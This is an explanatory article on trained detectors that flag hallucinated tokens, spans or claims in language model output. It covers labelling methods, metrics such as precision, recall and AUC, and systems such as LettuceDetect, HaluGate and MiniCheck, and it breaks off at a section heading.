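# Learned detectors that flag errors in language model output, and the error probabilities they assign

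## What does it mean to flag part of an answer as wrong?

A language model can write a fluent paragraph in which most statements are right and one or two are wrong. An error detector is a second, trained model that checks such a paragraph and marks the words, claims or steps that are probably wrong, often giving each a number between 0 and 1. Some developers call it a safeguard or guardrail model. The model whose text it checks is called the generator. Many of these errors are called hallucinations, meaning content stated as fact that is false or that the supplied source does not support.

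A short example can illustrate most of the vocabulary. It is adapted from vLLM's *Token-Level Truth*, which describes a detection pipeline built around an open-source program for running language models. A user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. The generator queries a database, which returns the dates 1887–1889, a height of 330 metres and the location Paris. The generator then writes, "The Eiffel Tower was built in 1950, is 500 metres tall and stands in Paris." The date and height are wrong, even though the database returned the correct values.

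### The unit of a flag

A flag is a mark that a detector puts on part of the text. The detector's designers choose how large that part should be, and the same answer looks quite different at each size.

| Unit | Units in the answer | What a perfect detector marks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 1 | everything |
| Sentence | 1 | everything |
| Claim | 3 | the date and the height, but not the city |
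| Span | not fixed in advance | "1950" and "500 metres" |
| Token | 15, if each word is one token | "1950", "500" and "metres" |

A single verdict on the whole answer is enough to withhold it or ask the generator for another try. In *SHAM-Bench*, a collection of tests for detectors that mark spans, Huang and Lane (2026) acknowledge that such verdicts are useful for screening. But the verdict rejects Paris along with 1950, and it gives whoever has to repair the answer no place to start.

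Flagging whole sentences narrows the search for errors in a long text, and people label sentences more consistently than individual tokens. In *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (Zhou, Neubig and colleagues, 2020), three bilingual annotators marked unsupported content in machine translations. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was about 0.67 for sentences and 0.56 for tokens. Flagging the sentence doesn't narrow the search in the Eiffel Tower answer, because all three facts are in one sentence.

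A claim is a single statement that can be true or false, which makes it the natural thing to check. But another model has to extract the claims from the text, and each claim then has to be matched to the words it came from. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, used an OpenAI model to extract the claims and matched each one to the original tokens. One token can belong to several claims. For example, "The Eiffel Tower" is the subject of two false claims and a true one. They did not highlight such tokens.

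Spans, continuous stretches of text of any length, show a reader exactly where to look, but it can be unclear where an error starts and ends. For example, the same error could be marked as "1950" or "built in 1950". vLLM reports the first as the flagged span but uses the second to illustrate the phrase that a further model compares with the source. Omissions are even harder to mark because the missing word isn't there to flag. If a generator turns "this is not a book" into "this is a book", Zhou and colleagues mark the nearby words "this is" instead.

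A token is the word or piece of a word that a language model reads and writes as one unit. A token-level detector scores every token and then joins neighbouring flagged tokens into spans, so nobody has to divide the text into sentences or steps beforehand. For this reason, *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses tokens for mathematical solutions written as free-form text. However, a token means little by itself, and one such as "500" is neither true nor false. If the answer had given the year as 1850, a model that reads years in two pieces would have had to classify the correct "18" as either part of the mistake or not.

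Fine labels can be converted mechanically into coarse ones. Huang and Lane count a token or a sentence as wrong if any marked span overlaps it. No such rule turns coarse labels into fine ones. Converting to coarser labels can also make errors look more common. In one set of older machine-written summaries in their collection, annotators had marked 46.6 percent of the words, but 91 percent of the summaries contained at least one marked word.

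### What counts as wrong

The date 1950 contradicts the database record and is also factually wrong. Often a statement has only one of these faults. If the answer had added that the tower is made of iron, the addition would be true but absent from the record. A detector that compares the answer with its source should flag it, while a detector of false facts should not. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) notes that a correct statement can count as hallucinated in RAGTruth, a set of model answers in which people marked every span that the supplied text contradicts or fails to support. The source can also be wrong. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model writes 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the source.

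A statement about the world can be false without contradicting any source. It is judged against the world itself, or some authority on it, and Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) observe in *HalluLens* that such an authority can be hard to define and at times controversial. They would reserve the word "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the input or the training data. For example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 might be asked, after the 2024 Paris games, which city hosted the latest Summer Olympics, and answer Tokyo. By their definition this is not a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the model's training data. The answer is still false, so a detector of factual errors should flag it.

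An answer can also contain a mistake in reasoning. "The tower is 330 metres tall, so two of them stacked would reach 560 metres" starts from a correct figure that the source supports, but gets the sum wrong. To catch the error, a person or a system has to redo the step, because no document gives the answer. Min and colleagues consider these errors much harder to spot than contradictions of a trusted source, because the text around them stays coherent. Later steps may also follow correctly from the wrong number.

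The labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are defined inconsistently in this literature, so it is safer to say what the text was checked against. In *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it conflicts with the input and extrinsic if it conflicts with the training data. Zhou and colleagues judge both kinds against the input. They call an error intrinsic if it distorts the input's content and extrinsic if it adds content. vLLM calls a contradiction of the supplied source extrinsic, which is intrinsic under the *HalluLens* definition.

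### Why the generator's own probabilities are not enough

The generator assigns a probability to every token it writes, which measures how likely that token was to come next given the text so far. Multiplying the values for successive tokens gives the probability of a whole phrase. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) distinguishes both of these from the probability of a meaning, which requires grouping the different phrases that express it. A second model is needed to detect errors because none of these three is the probability that a statement is false.

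The same true statement can be worded in many ways, such as saying that a tower "was finished in 1889", "was completed in 1889" or "dates from 1889". The generator splits its probability among these wordings, so each may look unlikely even if the generator gives no weight to any other year. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the product of token probabilities also shrinks as a response gets longer, even when a shorter response means the same. For example, ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of 0.35, and twenty have a product of 0.12.

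Fadeeva and colleagues sort the generator's uncertainty at each word into three parts: which claim to make next, which wording to use, and which value to state. Only uncertainty about the value bears on truth. Their measure, claim-conditioned probability, tries to isolate it:

claim-conditioned probability = (probability of all alternatives with the same meaning) ÷ (probability of all alternatives that make the same type of claim)

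Suppose that after "The Eiffel Tower was built in" a generator assigns probabilities of 0.40 to "1889", 0.10 to "1887" and 0.50 to "Paris", and then writes "1889". The token probability is 0.40. But "Paris" would have begun a different claim, about place, so the method excludes it from the denominator, and the claim-conditioned probability is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. The method sorts the alternatives with a natural language inference model, which classifies one text as implying another, contradicting it or doing neither. Alternatives that imply the original wording count as having the same meaning. Those that contradict it count as the same type of claim with a different value, and the method ignores the rest. In a generated biography of the singer Madonna, the plain probability of the wording flagged a correct claim, while the claim-conditioned probability flagged an incorrect number of awards.

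This is a real improvement, but it still measures the generator's doubt. A generator that has learned a wrong date can state it with a probability close to 1. Agnimo and colleagues tested how far doubt and error coincide, using 46 measures of uncertainty, four datasets and three models. The link varied widely and was often weak. It was reasonably strong for short factual answers and weakest on RAGTruth, which tests whether an answer sticks to its source. For one of the models, Llama-2-13B, counting the tokens in the response worked better on RAGTruth than any measure of uncertainty, since longer responses contained more errors. All three models are small and old by current standards, so the figures may not carry over, but the difference between unlikely wording and a false statement does not depend on model size.

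### Scores, thresholds and measures

A detector gives each part of the text an error score between 0 and 1, with higher values meaning more likely wrong. It flags every part that scores above a threshold. Min and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5, and the default in vLLM's pipeline is 0.8.

The Eiffel Tower answer has fifteen words, three of them wrong. Suppose a detector assigns an error probability of 0.96 to "1950", 0.91 to "500", 0.84 to "Paris", 0.81 to "tall", 0.62 to "metres" and less than 0.2 to each of the other ten. With a threshold of 0.8, it flags four words.

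- Precision is the share of flagged parts that are really wrong. Two of the four flags are right, so precision is 50 percent.
- Recall is the share of wrong parts that the detector flags. It found "1950" and "500" and missed "metres", so recall is two out of three, or 67 percent.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.57. A detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging nothing, or by flagging a great deal at random.
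- The false positive rate is the share of correct parts that the detector flags: "Paris" and "tall" out of twelve correct words, or 17 percent.

The false positive rate seems mild next to a precision of 50 percent, even though both reflect the same two false alarms. This is because the false positive rate divides the false alarms by the number of correct words, which outnumber wrong ones four to one. The share of all parts that are wrong, flagged or not, is called the base rate. It is 20 percent here and a good deal lower in most real text.

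A detector's measured accuracy depends as much on the unit being scored as on the detector itself. If a claim counts as flagged whenever one of its words is, the same output flags all three claims, two of them wrong, for a precision of 67 percent and a recall of 100 percent. Scored on the answer as a whole, the detector is perfect. Scoring by token also treats the two false alarms alike, although the flag on "tall" only extends slightly past a real error, while the flag on "Paris" leads a reader to check a correct fact.

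AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong part gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct part, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Three wrong and twelve correct words make 36 pairs. The wrong word scores higher in all but two of them ("metres" against "Paris" and "metres" against "tall"), so the AUC is 34/36, or 0.94. A detector can therefore rank words very well even though half of its flags are mistaken.

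AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it at 0.94. Calibration depends on the values themselves. If a detector is calibrated, about 80 percent of the parts it scores at 0.8 are wrong. Fifteen words are far too few to test this.

### Origins

Speech recognition researchers were already using a second model to estimate whether a first model's output was correct. *Confidence Estimation for Translation Prediction* (Gandrabur and Foster, 2003) applied the idea to machine translation, using a system that suggested the next few words to a human translator. A small neural network estimated the probability that each suggestion was correct from the translation model's own probability and features such as the difficulty of the sentence. With the threshold set to keep 80 percent of the correct suggestions, the network rejected 77 percent of the wrong ones for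 the weakest translation model, compared with 66 percent using the translation model's probability alone. For two better models, the gain was only about one percentage point. *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation* (Ueffing and Ney, 2007) labelled every word correct or incorrect, partly to show human editors where to look.

The task became a public competition with WMT's *Shared Task* (2013), at a yearly workshop on machine translation. Labeling took little extra human work because software compared each machine translation with a version that a human editor had corrected, and marked the words the editor had replaced or deleted. *OpenKiwi* (2019), a software package for this work, describes the later form, an OK or BAD tag for each word and for each gap where a word may be missing. *IndicQE-APE* (2026) still uses this method to derive tags for 40,685 translated segments.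 Some newer systems give more detail about each error. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that predicts error spans, each with a severity and a category.

A word tagged BAD is not necessarily false, because an editor who swaps a clumsy word for a smoother one produces the same tag as an editor who corrects a date. Zhou and colleagues therefore defined a narrower task, in which a token is wrong only if the source text does not support it, and applied it to summaries as well as translations. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Token-level Reference-free Hallucination Detection Benchmark for Free-form Text Generation*, then had the detector work without a source text. Their dataset, HADES, holds 10,954 passages in which the detector must judge a highlighted word or phrase from the surrounding text alone. In a pilot on text from the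 language model GPT-3, human annotators had trouble agreeing on what was wrong, so Liu and colleagues had software alter passages from Wikipedia and showed the annotators the original next to the altered version.

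## What examples does a detector learn from?

A detector learns from texts with their errors marked. Each token has a label, usually 1 for wrong and 0 for correct, and training adjusts the detector until its scores are close to the labels. Labels are expensive because most of what a language model writes is correct, so people have to read a great deal of text to find a few thousand errors. Careful readers also disagree about what is wrong. To get labelled text, developers pay people to mark real output, prompt or otherwise set up a model to make mistakes, have a model check facts on the web, or combine the votes of several models.

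### Marks made by people

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, gave six language models the same 2,965 tasks and collected 17,790 answers. Each task was to answer an everyday question from three retrieved passages, describe a restaurant or bar from a database record and customer reviews, or summarise a news article. Annotators with degrees in English, communications or a similar subject saw the source next to all six answers. They marked each error and labelled it as either a conflict with the source or an addition to it, and as either evident or subtle. For example, a wrong number is an evident conflict, while a word that changes the severity of what the source reports is a subtle one.

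Some of these labels depend on rules that could have been set differently. True details that are missing from the source count as errors here, but they carry an extra tag so that users of the data can exclude them. Saying that a bar has no wifi when the database has no entry for wifi also counts as an error and has its own tag.

Two annotators marked each answer independently. They agreed 91.8 percent of the time on whether an answer contained an error and 78.8 percent of the time on which spans were wrong. Answers on which they differed considerably went to a third review. Spans are harder to agree on because the same error can be marked in more than one way. For example, one question was how to prepare for an ultrasound, and a supplied passage gave 20 to 32 weeks as the best time for 3D scans and 24 to 30 weeks as the time for the best pictures. The model recommended an appointment "between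 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The label covers that whole phrase, but changing the two numbers would have corrected it, so another careful annotator might have marked only the numbers.

At least one span is marked in 43 percent of the answers. GPT-4 made errors in 406 of its 2,965 answers and Mistral-7B in 1,953. Nearly 90 percent of the answers with errors came from the four open-weight models in the set, all released in 2023. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) still uses the collection to test a new detector. But a detector trained on it learns mostly from the mistakes of models now several generations old.

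Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) estimate in *When Models Lie, We Learn* that marking the 5,934 answers in the question-answering part cost about $3,000, or roughly 50 cents each. The annotators earned $25 an hour.

Niu and colleagues tried to settle disagreements before they published the labels, while the organisers of Mu-SHROOM, a competition in finding false spans in 14 languages, recorded them in the labels. Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025) report in *SemEval-2025 Task 3* that 43 teams took part and that annotators disagreed a great deal about the spans. Each character in an answer has a "soft label", which is the share of annotators who marked it, and a "hard label", which is 1 if more than half of them did.

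According to one answer in the test set, printed in *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vemula and Krishnamurthy, 2025), Cape Verde participated in its first Summer Olympics "in 2000 in Sydney, Australia". Its first Games were actually in Atlanta in 1996. Suppose five annotators, A to E, all notice the error. A marks only the year. B marks the year and the city. C marks everything from "2000" to "Australia", and D also includes the "in" before "2000". E marks only "first", because Cape Verde did compete in Sydney in 2000.

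| Word | Marked by | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | E | 0.2 | 0 |
| in (before the year) | D | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2000 | A, B, C, D | 0.8 | 1 |
| in (before the city) | C, D | 0.4 | 0 |
| Sydney | B, C, D | 0.6 | 1 |
| Australia | C, D | 0.4 | 0 |

All five annotators are certain that the sentence is false, yet no word has a soft label of 1. The 0.4 on "Australia" reflects disagreement about where the error ends. Vemula and Krishnamurthy describe the data field that holds this number as the probability that the span is a hallucination, which is easy to misread as doubt about the facts. According to ODESIA (2025), a catalogue of language datasets, the raw marks are public, along with an ID for each annotator, so users can work out other kinds of label from them.

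The competition compares two sets of marks by intersection over union, which is the number of characters marked in both sets divided by the number marked in at least one. In the example, A marks the four characters of "2000", while the hard label covers the ten characters of "2000" and "Sydney". A's score is therefore 0.4, even though A found the error and marked nothing that the majority left out.

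Real annotators do about as well. In *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) marked the 50 English practice answers themselves and compared their marks with the official hard labels. They averaged 0.43, and the best individual scored 0.48. Their best automatic system scored 0.57, which they describe as better than human accuracy. But they didn't have the reference pages that the official annotators had used, and they suspect that their marking rules also differed. The comparison therefore shows that the system reproduced the official annotators' marks better than the researchers did, but not that it was better at finding falsehoods.

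### Text written to contain errors

A cheaper method is to start with a correct text and have a language model put errors into it. Rykov and colleagues describe FAVA, a model that finds and corrects errors, as trained on answers into which language models had inserted specified types of mistakes. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) uses this method on questions whose answers appear word for word in a Wikipedia article. GPT-5-mini rewrites each correct answer to make it wrong. A random number sets how wrong, and its average of 0.2 keeps most of the errors subtle. The process also gives the position of each error, which determines the token labels.

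When a model inserts errors into text, the labels are cheap to produce and consistent. But Niu and colleagues warn that these artificial errors can differ substantially from the ones models make naturally. A detector might learn to recognise the style of the model that inserted them.

For PsiloQA, a dataset in 14 languages, Rykov and colleagues wanted natural mistakes at a similar price. They got them by withholding the source:

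1. GPT-4o reads a Wikipedia passage and writes three questions of varying difficulty, with correct answers.
2. Other language models, 24 in all, answer the questions without seeing the passage. Many of the questions are too obscure for them, so they make mistakes of their own.
3. GPT-4o compares each answer with the passage and the correct answer, and tags the words that are wrong.
4. Filters remove badly tagged answers, subjective or incomplete questions, and refusals to answer.

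The resulting dataset has 63,792 training examples and about 6,000 more for validation and testing. Labelling with GPT-4o cost an estimated $535, less than a cent per example.

To check the labels, three annotators with master's degrees marked errors in 100 of the English test answers. The marks of any two annotators overlapped by 76.8 percent on average, measured by intersection over union. GPT-4o's marks overlapped by 71.0 percent with the pooled marks of all three. GPT-4o therefore agrees with people nearly as much as they agree with each other, at least when it is given the passage. The check covers only one of the 14 languages, and the questions are short and factual.

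The method also makes errors far more common than they are in ordinary use. Huang and Lane report that 96 percent of PsiloQA's training examples contain a hallucination, but Rykov and colleagues' own statistics list about 14,000 examples without one, which would put the share closer to 80 percent. Both figures are well above RAGTruth's 43 percent. The obscure questions explain part of this, and discarding refusals probably raises the share further, since a refusal contains no hallucination. A detector learns how common errors are as well as what they look like, and Huang and Lane attribute the PsiloQA detector's excessive flagging on other data to this imbalance.

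### A model that checks facts on the web

PsiloQA's labels depend on having the right passage. A long answer about a court case, for example, may contain dozens of names, dates and citations, which no single passage covers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 look up these items, which they call entities, with web search. They chose entities because each has a clear beginning and end in the text, whereas a claim often has to be reworded before anyone can check it.

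The examples came from prompts that invite specific detail: questions on narrow topics, biographies, requests for references, and famous American legal cases. A generator wrote a long answer to each. Claude then copied out each entity, searched for evidence and chose one of three verdicts: supported, not supported, or insufficient information. Claude was instructed to judge each entity in context, so a real person credited with someone else's discovery should not count as supported. It was also instructed to ignore small technicalities and look for things the generator had plainly made up.

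Claude occasionally reported a mistake in a sentence that the answer did not contain, so the researchers discarded every entity that they could not match to the original text. They then counted both "not supported" and "insufficient information" as hallucinated. A label of 1 therefore means that the search did not confirm the entity, but the entity may still be correct.

Some errors involve more than a single entity. In "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", the academy and the year both exist, but the election may never have happened. Claude sometimes labelled the whole phrase in such cases. Half of the labelled spans are at most five tokens long, but a minority are much longer.

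Obeso and colleagues audited the labels in two main ways. In the first, a person looked up a random sample of 50 entities without seeing Claude's verdicts and reached the same verdict as Claude on 84 percent of them. With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 71 to 92 percent. This audit also can't reveal errors that Claude never picked out.

The other audit used known errors. A model reworded Wikipedia passages as conversation, and a model then inserted 904 false dates, numbers and attributions across 100 texts. The labelling process found 729 of them, or 80.6 percent. Claude correctly labelled every inserted error that it checked, but it didn't pick out the other 175 for checking. It also wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged entities that it checked. The researchers add that facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than the ones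 language models usually get wrong.

When most entities are true, a false alarm rate of 15.8 percent means that many of the entities labelled as hallucinated are actually true. Suppose Claude checks 1,000 entities, of which 200 are false. If it flags all 200 false entities and 126 of the 800 true ones, 39 percent of the 326 entities it labels as hallucinated are true.

When Obeso and colleagues had the stronger Claude Opus 4 relabel 224 answers, their detectors' AUC rose by only about 0.01. This suggests that the choice between the two labelling models matters little, although two models from the same company could easily make the same mistakes. The researchers call their method expensive but give no price. They published their labelled data, about 25,000 answers from five models, for others to reuse. Labels for one model's answers also worked for training a detector on another model.

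### Critics that vote

Web search is little help in finding a wrong step in a calculation, so Min and colleagues used language models as critics for mathematics. GPT-4o-mini wrote two solutions to each problem, and four other models (GPT-4.1, o4-mini, QwQ-32B and a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1) listed passages as wrong. Only 64 percent of the listed passages matched the solution exactly, because the critics often misquoted it. After o4-mini corrected the quotations, 98 percent matched.

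Each critic reads a solution several times, because its verdict can change from one reading to the next. A token's score from one critic is the share of readings in which that critic objected to it. The final label is a weighted average over the four critics:

label = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄, where the weights w add up to 1

Here a₁ is the first critic's share of objections, and so on. To find the weights, Min and colleagues took a small set of solutions labelled by stronger, more expensive models (GPT-5 and o3 in their mathematical work) and minimized the average squared difference from those labels. A critic that often disagrees with the labels gets a small weight.

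In the previous section's example, the heights of two 330-metre towers are added to give "560 metres". If the four critics flag "560" in 0, 25, 50 and 100 percent of their readings, equal weights give a label of 0.44. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the wrong number would be labelled correct. With learned weights of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.70, the label would be 0.80, which is above the threshold.

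Replacing equal weights with learned ones raised the F1 of the four critics' combined labels from 60.2 to 78.2 on solutions with errors, measured against labels from GPT-5 and o3. With only GPT-4.1 and o4-mini voting, F1 rose from 70.0 to 78.8. Including the two weaker critics therefore lowered F1 by 9.8 points in an equal vote and by 0.6 points in a weighted one. The comparison somewhat favours the learned weights, because GPT-5 and o3 supplied both the labels used to fit the weights and those used to evaluate the result.

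Min and colleagues then removed solutions that had a wrong final answer but no objections, and solutions in which every token's label was below 0.5. They added back a small number of fully correct solutions, which left about 49,000 examples. The filter removes many bad labels, but it also removes the errors that most divided the critics, which are likely to be the subtle ones.

People rated a sample of labels from 1 to 5 on whether the marked passages were wrong and whether the marks covered the main errors. The average was 4.63 for mathematics and science and 4.55 for computer code. These ratings don't directly measure the quality of the critics' votes on which the detector trained, because the raters judged the test labels from the stronger models. Even for the test labels, the ratings are limited evidence of quality, because the raters had help from another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro,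 and judging marks already on the page is easier than finding the errors unaided.

### What the labels allow a score to mean

Training pulls a detector's score towards the average label for text of the same kind. Suppose that many similar tokens have labels that average a. The usual training penalty, called cross-entropy, for giving them all the score s is

penalty = −a log s − (1 − a) log(1 − s)

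The training loss is smallest when the detector's score equals the average label. If training counts all tokens equally, the best possible detector therefore predicts that average, and the meaning of its score depends on what the labels recorded.

| Source of the labels | What an ideal detector's score of 0.8 means |
|---|---|
| Mu-SHROOM's soft labels | On average, 80 percent of annotators would mark this character |
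| Inserted errors | 80 percent of such tokens in the altered texts belong to an inserted error |
| Web search | There is an 80 percent chance that Claude would fail to confirm this entity |
| Weighted critics | On average, the critics' weighted share of objections is 80 percent |

Only the inserted errors give something close to a chance of being false, and then only for text with the same mixture of errors. For the others, the distance between the label and the truth can be large. In Obeso and colleagues' second audit, checked entities that were false always got the label 1, and true ones got it 15.8 percent of the time. If an entity has a probability p of being false, the chance that it is labelled as hallucinated is therefore

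p + 0.158 × (1 − p)

For an entity with a 5 percent chance of being false, this comes to 0.20. A detector that had learned these labels perfectly would therefore give that entity a score four times its true probability of being false. It would also give 0.16 to an entity that was certainly true.

This calculation assumes that labelling mistakes are random. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of examples, which helps to explain why Min and colleagues' detector outperformed three of the four critics that had labelled its training data. Systematic mistakes don't cancel out, so if web search tends to miss true but obscure facts, the detector learns to treat obscure facts as hallucinations. Similarly, if all four critics overlook the same kind of algebraic slip, the label is 0 however many times they read the solution and whatever weights are used.

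Label noise also distorts the measured accuracy of a detector, because the test labels usually come from the same process as the training labels. In the earlier example of 1,000 entities, 200 are false and 326 are labelled as hallucinated. A flawless detector would flag exactly the 200 false ones, but its measured recall would be only 61 percent because 126 true entities are labelled as hallucinated. A worse detector that had learned Claude's tendency to label obscure facts as hallucinated could get a higher recall.

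Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that such noise limits both training and evaluation. Human labels can be noisy too. Huang and Lane used GPT-5.4 to examine the marked spans that one detector had missed entirely, and it classified 64 percent of them as mistakes by the human annotators.

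## How does a detector check an answer against a source?

Many systems give the generator a source to work from, such as retrieved passages or a database record. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A detector can compare the answer with the same source. To check an answer about the Eiffel Tower, for example, it needs no facts about the tower beyond those in the source.

### Scoring every token in one pass

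Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, built their detector on ModernBERT, which is an encoder: a language model that reads a whole text at once and represents each token as a list of numbers, instead of writing new text. The check has four steps:

1. Software joins the source, the question and the answer into one input of up to 4,096 tokens, with markers between the three parts.
2. The encoder processes the input in layers. In each layer, the numbers for a token take in information from other tokens on both sides of it. The numbers for "1950" in the answer can therefore come to reflect "1887–1889" in the source.
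3. A small final layer converts the numbers for each answer token into two values, z₀ for "supported" and z₁ for "hallucinated".
4. Software turns the two values into an error score, flags every token that scores above 0.5, and merges neighbouring flagged tokens into spans.

The error score is

error score = e^z₁ ÷ (e^z₀ + e^z₁)

For example, if "1950" gets z₀ = −1 and z₁ = 2, its error score is 0.95. Kovács and Recski trained the final layer and the encoder together on RAGTruth's human-marked answers. Only answer tokens count towards the training penalty, so the model is not trained to label the source.

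The threshold affects where spans start and end, as well as how many there are. In the first section's example, the scores were 0.96 for "1950", 0.91 for "500", 0.62 for "metres", 0.81 for "tall" and 0.84 for "Paris". With a threshold of 0.5, the spans are "1950", "500 metres tall" and "Paris". With a threshold of 0.8, "metres" is no longer flagged, so "500" and "tall" become separate spans.

The encoder is fast because it scores all tokens in one pass. Kovács and Recski report speeds of 30 to 60 answers per second on a single graphics processor. On RAGTruth's test answers, the larger of the two versions, with 396 million parameters, flagged spans with a precision of 64.9 percent and a recall of 54.0 percent, for an F1 of 58.9, counted by characters. GPT-4 Turbo, given only a prompt, had an F1 of 28.3. It flagged slightly more of the text that human annotators had marked, but more than four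 fifths of what it flagged was outside those marks.

### HaluGate: a classifier before and after

vLLM's pipeline, HaluGate, uses a token classifier of the same design and adds one model before it and another after it. All three are versions of ModernBERT. The pipeline is off by default, according to vLLM Semantic Router's *Hallucination Detection*, the documentation for the software that contains it.

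| Stage | Input | Default threshold | Median time | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt classifier | The user's prompt | 0.6 | 12 ms | 28 ms |
| Extraction of the source | Database or tool results | none | 1 ms | 3 ms |
| Token classifier | Source, question and answer | 0.8 | 45 ms | 89 ms |
| Inference model | Source and one flagged span | 0.9 | 18 ms | 42 ms |
| Total | | | 76 ms | 162 ms |

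The prompt classifier separates requests that call for facts from those that don't. "When was the Eiffel Tower built?" calls for facts, so the answer goes on to the next stage. The classifier's model card, llm-semantic-router's *HaluGate Sentinel*, lists creative writing, coding, opinions and pure reasoning as requests that need no check. The developers trained the classifier on 50,000 prompts, and it sorted 96.4 percent of the validation prompts correctly. They estimate that about 35 percent of real prompts need no check and put the efficiency gain from skipping them at 72.2 percent. But if all inputs were equally long, skipping 35 percent of them would save only 35 percent of the detection work.

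The token classifier then reads the database record, the question and the answer, and flags "1950" and "500 metres". The last model, a natural language inference model, compares the record with the phrase "built in 1950" and returns "contradiction", to which HaluGate assigns a severity of 4. If the answer had added that the tower is made of iron, which the record doesn't mention, the severity would be 2. If the token classifier had wrongly flagged "Paris", HaluGate would drop the flag because the record supports the phrase.

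The totals in the table add up the stages, with the inference model run once. The Eiffel Tower answer has two flagged spans, so it would take somewhat longer unless the software checks both together. The token classifier also takes longer on longer sources, about 125 ms for 4,000 tokens and 365 ms for 16,000. These times are still short compared with the 5 to 30 seconds that vLLM gives as typical for writing the answer, or the 2 to 5 seconds for having GPT-4 check it.

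vLLM's developers added the inference model because the token classifier is not very accurate alone. The classifier misses nearly half of hallucinated tokens, and about a third of its flags are false alarms, giving it an F1 of 59 percent. These figures are almost the same as Kovács and Recski's. The developers say the token classifier provides recall and the inference model provides precision. But the inference model can only remove flags, so it can't recover errors that the classifier missed. Because the classifier's recall is 54 percent, F1 would rise to only 70 percent even if the inference model removed every false alarm and kept every correct flag. The developers give no measured accuracy for the full pipeline.

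The developers also tried to do both jobs with one token classifier that had five classes, including "supported", "contradiction" and "fabrication". Its F1 was 21.7 percent, and they conclude that token classification can't identify why something is wrong. One failed attempt is weak evidence for such a general conclusion, and classifying tokens into five classes is harder than into two. But later work supports their decision to use separate models. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) gave a separate classifier the correct spans and had it choose among three types of error, which it did correctly 82 percent of the time.

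### When the source is too long

A detector can't check an answer against text that it doesn't read. Contracts and clinical reports often exceed 15,000 tokens, while many encoders accept about 8,000. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper by developers of HaluGate, tested what happens when software cuts such documents to fit. A language model wrote answers based on 337 documents, averaging 17,500 tokens, and inserted errors into half of the answers. A detector limited to 8,000 tokens had a recall of 0.06, compared with 0.55 for one that could read 32,000.

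Liu and colleagues attribute the misses to evidence outside the shorter window. This explanation is incomplete, because a detector should flag any statement it finds no support for, so shortening the source should cause false alarms rather than misses. Because the answer comes last in the combined input, the cut may have removed some of the answers too.

The longer window also came with lower accuracy on shorter inputs. On RAGTruth, where every input fits in the shorter window, the long-window detector's token F1 was 0.53, compared with 0.62 for the larger LettuceDetect model. In a separate test, the underlying encoder reliably used information up to about 2,000 tokens away but struggled beyond about 4,000. A 32,000-token window therefore doesn't guarantee that the detector will connect a statement with a distant clause in a contract.

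### Checking whole sentences

Some detectors give one verdict per sentence. The model that Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) describe in *MiniCheck* reads one sentence and one document and returns a score for how well the document supports the sentence. If there are several documents, it scores the sentence against each and keeps the highest score:

support = the highest of M(document 1, sentence), M(document 2, sentence), …

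The sentence passes if this value exceeds 0.5. The rule assumes that a single document can support the whole sentence. If one database record gave the Eiffel Tower's dates and another gave its height, a correct sentence stating both could fail against each record. Joining the records into one document would solve this.

A claim often contains several facts, so MiniCheck's training examples require the model to check all of them. GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences that support a fact only when read together, and then a document containing both. Removing one of the sentences produced a very similar document that no longer supports the claim. A model with 770 million parameters, trained on about 14,000 examples made by this and a related method plus 21,000 from an existing dataset, reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7 percent, against GPT-4's 75.3. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of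 supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing gives 50 percent. Running the test cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their models can't easily show which words in a sentence are wrong. They suggest splitting the sentence into separate facts and checking each one, but this takes two to four times as long and lowered their best model's accuracy by 1.4 points.

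Accuracy on this kind of check has risen only modestly since. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports 79.5 percent on the same benchmark, which now has an eleventh dataset. Its system asks up to three models about each part of a claim and counts a contradiction only when two of them agree. The best single model on the public leaderboard also scores about 79.5 percent. Two of the three models, used alone, accepted about 89 percent of supported claims but caught only about 67 percent of unsupported ones.

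### Writing out the unsupported words

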